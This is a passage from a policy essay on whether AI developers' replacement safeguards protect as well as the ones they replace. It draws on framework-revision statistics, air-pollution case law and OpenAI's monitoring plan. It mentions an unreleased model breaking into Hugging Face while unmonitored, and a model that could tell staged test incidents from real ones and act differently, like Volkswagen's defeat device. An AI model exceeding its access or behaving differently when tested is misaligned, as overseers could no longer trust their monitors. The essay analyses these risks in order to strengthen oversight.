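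Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened or removed the commitment or moved it somewhere less binding or less visible. Including the 173 new commitments and counting each as a strengthening lowers that share to 48%. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it strengthened a commitment in some ways and weakened it in others, and excluding these mixed changes lowers the 75% to 70%. None of these figures measures protection, since one important new commitment could provide more protection than ten minor ones that a developer dropped.

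Developers had published some account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, for eight of the pairs. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published none. The eight pairs contained 392 material changes, including new commitments. On a lenient reading, the accounts left out 30% of these changes entirely. On a strict reading, the figure was 64%, which also includes changes where the account named only the type of commitment or left out what happened to it. For example, a reader might learn that procedural commitments had changed, but not which ones or whether they had become weaker.

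On the strict reading, weakenings were also more likely to be silent than strengthenings (70% compared with 52%). Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide them, because changelog writers may be keener to describe what they have added. Long accounts were not much more informative than short ones, but those that listed more separate items tended to leave less out. The most complete kind of account is a marked-up copy of the text, which Anthropic has published for five of its revisions. Zhu excluded those revisions from the 64% figure, so it doesn't cover the most transparent cases.

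The percentages are less certain than they look. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and Zhu then reviewed the doubtful and disputed cases. No other person coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 and agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and whether they were weakenings, but less on whether the developer had announced them. Agreement on that question was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Models from the same family may also share blind spots, and their developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study.

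In that sample, the other models' strict rates were 52% and 55%, compared with 58% for Zhu. Grouping the changes by section of the framework lowers the overall strict rate from 64% to 49%. On the strict reading, then, developers' accounts fail to identify roughly half to two thirds of material changes. Even at the lower end of that range, the accounts are a poor basis for judging equivalence.

An auditor who compares a developer's conduct only with its current framework will treat every unnoticed weakening as the new baseline. Zhu therefore proposes that developers list each material change and its direction. Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU code requires this. SB 53 requires a justification, and the EU code requires a description of how and why the framework changed, but a developer can satisfy either in general terms. The silent share was no lower in revisions from 2026, when SB 53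 was in force, than in earlier ones, though eight pairs are too few to say much about the law's effect.

Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria and found that some commitments seemed to have weakened without clear justification. They warn that without changelogs and reasons, outsiders can't easily distinguish legitimate adaptation from weakening. But even a complete list of changes would not be enough if a developer has never stated how much risk it would accept. Readers might know exactly which safeguard it replaced and still have no agreed level to compare the result with. Every developer in the study scored below 25% on defining that level.

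### Outsiders inside the companies

Outside reviewers can see more than readers of a changelog can. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of its policy first judge whether each risk report is adequate. At least 200 employees receive the full report, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. Anthropic must obtain a full external review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information an outside researcher would consider important. The trust that helps oversee Anthropic can also request a review.

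These reviews are set up well. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, the trust must approve them, and they see almost everything. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report, including any disagreement with its main claims, so a reviewer could challenge a claim that a replacement was equivalent. But the policy doesn't require the reviewer to compare the old safeguard with the new one, and the change will often have happened months before the review.

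About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that Anthropic reported a replacement on time without assessing whether the replacement worked.

Under a newer arrangement, evaluators work inside the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

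People with this kind of access might learn of a replacement before it happened and test both versions, which would be much better than reading about it afterwards. Neither company is known to require such a test before changing a safeguard. Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank examiner represents a regulator that can order the bank to act, while these evaluators are there because the company agreed to have them.

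The US government has also pressed for outside checks. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. On December 3, the White House announced that the six companies had agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by December 31. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post) reports that they must also have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

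The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards they might audit against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The announced commitments also don't include a comparison of old and new safeguards. The controls described so far are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, so an auditor might never look at a classifier that blocks weapons requests. The companies could still give their auditors a broader task, and it would be sensible to include testing whether a new safeguard is equivalent to the one it replaces.

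### What prior approval would require

None of these arrangements requires an AI developer to get an authority's approval before replacing a safeguard. One reason for caution about requiring approval is that the authority would need enough experts to answer quickly. In a statement reproduced with the EU code, the people who led the drafting of its safety chapter praised the AI Office's technical staff but wrote that there were too few of them and that they constantly faced urgent deadlines. They supported expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

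A developer also has to change its classifier at once when someone publishes a new jailbreak, and a 60-day review would leave the model vulnerable in the meantime. Nuclear rules have an exception for emergencies, section 50.54(x), which lets an operator depart from its license if it must act immediately to protect the public and no permitted action would obviously be enough. An AI developer could similarly fix the classifier first and submit its evidence afterwards.

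Approval makes most sense for planned changes that save the developer money, such as a move to a smaller classifier, because these are rarely urgent and the developer has most reason to judge them generously. As nuclear plant operators do, the developer could answer a fixed set of written questions about each change and send only the larger changes for approval.

Deciding which changes are small would be difficult. Under the nuclear guidance, a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident is at most 10%. For a classifier that lets through 5% of attempts, that is a rise of half a percentage point, and ruling it out would take about 40,000 independent attempts on each version. For a classifier that lets through 0.1%, it would take about two million on each. Developers could seldom gather that much evidence before a routine change, so the authority would have to accept weaker evidence or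 review most changes itself.

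## Rules that fix some measures and leave others replaceable

A non-regression rule doesn't have to demand the same proof for every safeguard. It can require a developer to keep the measures whose effects are hard to measure, and let it replace the others once it has shown that people will be protected at least as well. Until then, the old safeguard stays in use. Write Fixed for the measures that the developer must keep and M for the margin. The mixed rule is then

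Fixed ⊆ New, and P(New, T) ≥ P(Old, T) − M

If Fixed is empty, this is the outcome-level rule. Adding measures to Fixed brings the rule closer to the measure-level one. The hard part is deciding which measures belong in Fixed. Versions of this question have come up in US air pollution law since 1990.

### Swapping one pollution control for another

Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for pollutants in outdoor air, and each state writes a plan for meeting them. When Congress amended the Act in 1990, it protected the controls already in place. In areas that exceed the limit for a pollutant, Section 193, reproduced in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *General savings clause* (2013), prohibits modifying a control that dates from before November 15, 1990, "unless the modification insures equivalent or greater emission reductions of such air pollutant".

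Suppose a city has too much soot in its air, and a 1989 rule requires its power plant to use filters that remove 4 tons of soot a day. The city would rather restrict wood stoves. It can drop the filters if the restriction would remove 5 tons a day, but not if it would remove only 3, even if the restriction would be far cheaper or would also reduce carbon monoxide.

Section 193 is stricter than anything in the AI frameworks, because it has no margin and doesn't let a gain on one pollutant make up for a loss on another. But it covers only old controls in areas with dirty air, so it doesn't protect a better control that the city adopted in 1995.

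Section 110(l) of the Act covers any revision to a state's plan, including changes to newer controls. The EPA can't approve a revision that "would interfere" with meeting the limits, making reasonable progress toward them, or meeting any other requirement of the Act. The section doesn't mention equal reductions, but the EPA has interpreted it to let a state swap one control for another as long as emissions don't rise.

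The Sixth Circuit's *Kentucky Resources Council, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) tested that interpretation. The case concerned ozone, which forms when nitrogen oxides react in sunlight with volatile organic compounds (VOCs), such as paint and solvent fumes. Northern Kentucky had met the old ozone limit but exceeded a stricter new one. The state wanted to stop testing vehicle emissions in three counties. In exchange, it would require more efficient spray guns in auto body shops and less volatile solvents for cleaning metal parts. The EPA approved the swap, and an environmental group sued.

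The group argued that Kentucky should first work out how to meet the new limit, in a plan that wasn't due until June 2007. The court disagreed, holding that section 110(l) rules out only changes that would interfere, not all those that could, and that the EPA could reasonably approve a revision unless it found that the air would get worse. The burden of proof is different under a mixed rule, where the old control stays until someone shows that the new one is as good.

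The evidence for the replacements was also fairly thin. Kentucky estimated emissions by adjusting a 1996 inventory for population growth and applying standard factors, without measuring emissions at the businesses concerned. For the solvent rule, it assumed 80% compliance and a 67% cut where businesses complied, for an overall cut of about 54% (0.67 × 0.80).

The group cited a survey suggesting that 89% of shops already used the spray guns. If so, only about 11 of every 100 tons in claimed savings would have been new. The EPA found the survey unreliable, partly because it wasn't clear that any of the shops were in the three counties, and the court deferred to the agency's expertise. The criticism was fair, but it left open how many shops already had the guns. An AI developer could make the same mistake by crediting a new classifier with blocking requests that the model would have refused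 anyway.

Vehicle testing had also reduced nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide, but the two replacements the court examined targeted VOCs. A strict pollutant-by-pollutant rule would have required a replacement for each pollutant.

Kentucky had to keep the testing program in its plan as a contingency measure, to bring back if the air got worse. The idea is sensible, but the federal regulation required only that the governor commit to "adopt or consider adopting" the necessary rules. It also gave the state up to 18 months to submit them. A developer that keeps an old classifier in reserve would need to be able to restore it within hours.

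A court might decide the case differently today, because the decision relied on deference to the EPA's reading of an ambiguous statute, and the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024.

### Controls that nobody can quantify

Two months later, the D.C. Circuit (2006) considered which controls states had to keep when the EPA changed the ozone limit itself. The EPA had replaced a limit of 0.12 parts per million averaged over one hour with a stricter limit of 0.08 averaged over eight hours. It also reclassified areas, and some moved into categories with weaker requirements. Baton Rouge had been put in the "Severe" category because it still exceeded the old limit by 0.002 parts per million at a deadline for meeting it. Under the new system it was "Marginal", and its chamber of commerce argued that the city no longer had to carry out the controls for a Severe area.

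The court called the claim that a stricter limit entitled the city to weaker regulation "counterintuitive." Section 172(e) requires controls that are "not less stringent" when the EPA relaxes a limit, but doesn't mention what happens when the EPA tightens one. The EPA had concluded that the same principle should apply in that case, and the court agreed. When industry groups asked for a rehearing, the D.C. Circuit pointed out in *South Coast Air Quality Management District v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007) that otherwise the EPA could keep tightening the limit by the smallest possible amount and never impose the controls that Congress had scheduled for later.

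The EPA lost on a different point. It had let states drop or weaken several requirements that came with the old limit:

- permits for new and expanded factories, which in Severe areas had to offset each ton of new VOC emissions with cuts of 1.3 tons elsewhere
- fees for large polluters in areas that missed their deadlines
- contingency plans
- caps on vehicle emissions that transport planners had to respect

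The EPA defended the change to the permits by limiting "controls" to measures whose effect it could quantify and include in a model. The court held that anything designed to constrain ozone levels is a control, so the permits and the other three requirements had to stay. It noted that the EPA had never claimed that removing the permits would have no effect. The agency couldn't predict the size of the effect, but that is a poor reason to drop a safeguard.

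The EPA gave different reasons for dropping the other requirements, arguing, for example, that the fees weren't covered because nobody had yet had to pay them. The court replied that the EPA could then change the limit shortly before each deadline, and polluters would never pay. The prospect of the fees was also supposed to influence the states years in advance. The same reasoning applies to a developer's promise to pause if a model crosses a threshold. A non-regression rule that covered only safeguards already in use would let the developer drop the promise just before a model crossed the threshold.

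The D.C. Circuit also separated a change in the target from a change in how it is measured. The EPA had acknowledged that 0.09 parts per million over eight hours gave about the same protection as the old limit, so the court used that figure to decide which areas still had the level of pollution Congress had meant to address. The EPA objected that no exact conversion exists, and the court answered that this is why an approximation is necessary. A developer that adopts a harder jailbreak test faces a similar problem, and could solve it by running its old safeguard on the new test.

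The two cases suggest that people should replace a control only if they can estimate its effects. Neither court stated this as a principle, and the cases concerned different provisions. The D.C. Circuit also read the Act more strictly overall, saying that even areas that meet the limits may at most move a control into the contingency plan. According to Midpage, a legal research service, the court later struck down an EPA "substitute" test that would have let areas drop controls without meeting all five statutory conditions.

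### What the theory predicts

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), a well-known work in the economics of law, explains part of this. A rule, such as a speed limit, tells people in advance what they must do. A standard, such as "drive safely", leaves someone to decide afterwards whether they complied. Rules take more work to write, while standards take more work to follow and apply, so a rule is worthwhile when the same situation comes up often.

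Suppose a rule costs $100,000 to write and $1,000 each time someone applies it, and a standard costs $10,000 to write and $4,000 each time. The rule is cheaper if the number of uses, n, satisfies

100,000 + 1,000n < 10,000 + 4,000n

which means n must be more than 30. For AI safeguards, n has to be the number of uses before the rule goes out of date. A requirement to publish a report with every new model could last for decades. A detailed specification for a jailbreak classifier might last a few months, so it would rarely repay the cost of writing it.

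Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards differs from the distinction between measures and outcomes. "Stop 95% of attempts on this test" is a rule in Kaplow's sense, even though it specifies an outcome. Anthropic's promise to make a "strong attempt" not to raise risk significantly is a standard. A mixed rule should use precise requirements where it can, whether they specify measures or outcomes.

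In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argue that regulators should require outcomes when they can measure them. If they can't, but companies are similar enough for one solution to suit them all, regulators can require a particular technology. If neither condition holds, they can require companies to analyze their own risks and plan for them, which is roughly what AI safety frameworks do.

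Companies can also game rules that measure results. Volkswagen installed software that detected emissions tests and fully switched on the pollution controls only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. In *The Law of the Test* (2017), Coglianese and Jennifer Nash use the scandal to show that a performance requirement is only as good as the test used to check compliance.

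Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) apply this debate to frontier AI in *From Principles to Rules*. They recommend starting mostly with high-level principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", and adding more specific rules over time. Detailed rules are easier to enforce, but they can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. They base this recommendation on several assumptions, including that safety practices are still immature, that developers are best placed to improve them, and that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules.

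Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers' incentives don't match the public interest, so they want regulators and third parties to oversee closely how developers follow the principles. This oversight is essential because it is meant to make developers' flexibility safe, but nobody currently has to approve a developer's replacement safeguard, and outside review is patchy. Until that changes, there is a case for fixing more measures than Schuett and colleagues would. They accept that a more rules-heavy approach may be better if their assumptions don't hold.

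### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand shows what can happen when a rule requires results and nobody checks them properly. Under the Building Act of 1991, the country moved to a code that described how buildings should perform. Walls had to keep out water that could cause damage, but builders could either follow an approved design or persuade the local council or a private certifier that a different one would work.

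In the following years, builders built many houses with smooth, plaster-like cladding and little or no roof overhang. Water got in around windows and joints and couldn't drain or dry out, so the timber frames rotted. In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that about 42,000 homes were affected, with a range of 22,000 to 89,000. It put the total cost at NZ$11.3 billion.

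The theory fits this case well. An inspector can't tell whether a new wall will leak in five years, and by then the builder may have gone out of business. In a 2003 article on the crisis, the political scientist Peter May blamed weak accountability. Builders had gained freedom, but the people approving their work often lacked the evidence or the incentive to question it.

The leaks have other explanations, though. A timber standard revised in 1995 allowed untreated pine in wall frames. Treated timber would have rotted more slowly, so the change removed a second layer of protection at about the time the first, the cladding, was failing. Fashion, cheap construction and a shortage of skilled workers probably contributed too. British Columbia also had thousands of leaky apartments in the 1980s and 1990s under a more prescriptive building code, so this kind of failure can happen without a performance-based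 code. New Zealand kept its performance-based approach when it replaced the Act in 2004, but tightened the checks on builders and on those approving their work.

The untreated timber is the most useful part of the story for thinking about AI safeguards. Treating the timber would have seemed redundant to anyone who believed the walls kept water out, and a test on a dry wall would have supported that belief.

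### Sorting AI commitments

By this reasoning, a commitment should stay fixed if it's easy to check that the developer has carried it out but hard to measure what it achieves. It should be replaceable if people can test its results.

| Commitment | Can people check the act? | Can they measure the effect? | Suitable form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish safety findings with each new model | Easily | Hardly at all | Fixed |
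| Give outside evaluators access | Easily, by asking them | Only partly, from the flaws they find | Fixed |
| Report serious incidents | Fairly easily, once an incident is known | Hardly at all | Fixed |
| Filter dangerous requests | With inside access | Yes, by attacking the filter | Replaceable |
| Monitor the company's own models | With inside access | Yes, by staging incidents | Replaceable |
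| Protect model weights from theft | Yes, for individual controls | Only partly, from practice attacks | A fixed core, with the rest replaceable |

In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI made a commitment of the kind in the top row, saying it would continue to publish its findings under the framework with each frontier model release. The public can check whether OpenAI has published these findings, although nobody could say how many attacks the publications have prevented.

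Another reason to fix disclosure, access and incident reporting is that they supply the evidence people need to judge whether the replaceable safeguards are working. If a developer could swap evaluator access for an internal review that it considered equivalent, outsiders would find it much harder to check whether the two were equivalent, or to check any later claim. Keeping one of these commitments when it is useless usually wastes some paperwork and staff time, but wrongly dropping one may mean that nobody notices the next mistake.

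A fixed commitment still needs enough detail that a developer can't do less and still meet it. "Publish a safety report" would allow a developer to replace a 200-page report with a two-page summary. The commitment should list what the report must contain, such as test results, changes to safeguards and known failures.

The choice of which measures to fix is least clear for the security of model weights. Individual controls are easy to check, but a failed practice attack doesn't prove that a foreign intelligence service would fail too. A company could commit to keeping a few controls that work against almost any thief, such as two-person approval for access to the weights, and stay free to change the rest.

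### OpenAI's monitoring plan, written both ways

OpenAI's August 2026 monitoring plan includes a measure and a target for results. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The investigators examine the model's actions and its available reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorized access or attempts to defeat safeguards. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The target is an alert within 30 minutes.

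The commitment, written as a measure, might be "Classifiers will inspect every token in all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools." An auditor with access could check this from the logs. But the commitment would prevent OpenAI from moving to a system that inspected whole actions instead of tokens, even if that system caught more.

Fixing the 20% would be worse. It measures the computing power spent on monitoring, and a system that uses less may work at least as well, as Anthropic's later classifiers seem to. The percentage also doesn't measure how much OpenAI monitors. If the company spent 200 units of computing power monitoring 1,000 units of activity and then stopped monitoring half of that activity, it would spend 100 units on the remaining 500, which is still 20%. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI didn't say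 what share of its total computing power it monitors.

The commitment could be written as an outcome: "Staff will receive an alert within 30 minutes." This lets OpenAI use whatever technology works best, but the 30 minutes start only when the monitoring system surfaces the activity. Suppose a model takes 100 dangerous actions. One monitor detects 95 of them and sends each alert after 20 minutes, while another detects 60 and sends each alert after 5 minutes. Both meet the target, and the second looks better on speed, although it misses eight times as many actions.

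A better version would measure time from the start of the dangerous activity and count missed incidents: "In tests with staged incidents, at least 95% will produce an alert within 30 minutes of the start." OpenAI may already have much of what it needs to test this. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks among the ways the company evaluates its monitoring.

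An alert also protects people only if someone acts on it. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from training to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that these include a way to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is a good target because anyone with access could test it in a drill. But if the alert and the staff's decision whether to pause each take the full 30 minutes allowed, a model could keep running for an hour before anyone gives the order.

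Both versions also depend on which models they cover. When one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the monitoring wasn't running on it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. A promise to inspect every token or to send an alert within 30 minutes would have made no difference if it hadn't covered that model. The scope of the monitoring is easy to check, but its value is hard to estimate in advance, so the scope belongs in Fixed even if the monitoring technology doesn't.

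### An illustrative clause

The following clause is an illustration and doesn't come from any developer's framework.

> The developer will keep every commitment in List A, which covers disclosure, evaluator access, incident reporting and the scope of monitoring. It may replace a safeguard in List B only after outside testers have compared the old and new versions under the threat model and scope in List A. The 95% confidence interval must rule out a loss of more than 1 percentage point, measured against both the current version and the best earlier one. Until then, the old safeguard stays in use. In an emergency, the developer may make the change first but must complete the comparison within 30 days.

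Suppose List B contains a monitoring system that inspects every token, and that no earlier version was better. The developer proposes a cheaper system that inspects whole actions. Outside testers stage 2,000 incidents and run each one past both systems. The old system misses 100 (5%) and the new one misses 60 (3%). The old system alone misses 70 of the incidents, and the new one alone misses 30. The change in the miss rate is

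−0.02 ± 1.96 × √((0.05 − 0.02²)/2,000) = −0.02 ± 0.01

where 0.05 is the share of incidents on which the systems disagree. The new system therefore misses between 1 and 3 percentage points fewer incidents, and the developer can switch. A measure-level rule that listed token-by-token inspection would have forbidden this.

Now suppose the developer wants to stop monitoring short sessions to save money. It reports that the new system misses 5% of incidents, the same as before. That figure is accurate for long sessions, but 400 of the 2,000 staged incidents happen in short ones. The new system misses all 400, plus 80 of the other 1,600, for a total of 480, or 24%. The clause fixes the scope of the test, so the testers have to count the short sessions, and the new system fails. It would pass if the developer could limit the test to long sessions.

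The clause would not catch every disguised cut. If the new system can't recognize a kind of sabotage that the testers haven't thought of, the comparison may show no loss. Giving the testers time to develop new attacks against each system reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

In another case, the developer sincerely believes its new system is as good as the old one. The old system misses 100 of 2,000 incidents, the new one misses 104, and the two disagree on 124. The estimated loss is only 0.2 percentage points, but the interval runs from about −0.9 to +1.3. The new system might be better, or it might be worse by more than the margin, so the developer keeps the old one.

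The developer can run the new system alongside the old one while it arranges a larger test. With 5,000 incidents and the same proportions, the interval would run from about −0.5 to +0.9, and the new system would pass. The developer should fix the size of the new test in advance and use new incidents, since otherwise it could keep adding incidents until the new system happened to pass. Meanwhile it has to pay for both systems, and the new one may turn out to have been just as good all along. But the developer is better able to bear that cost than the people whom a weaker monitor would put at risk.

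A larger test may not help if the model can tell staged incidents from real ones. It might behave differently in each, much as the Volkswagen cars did, and then 5,000 staged incidents would reveal little more than 2,000. If the developer has good reason to suspect this, it should move the existing monitor to List A and keep it there until someone finds a test that the model can't recognize. The developer could still add the new system alongside the existing monitor.
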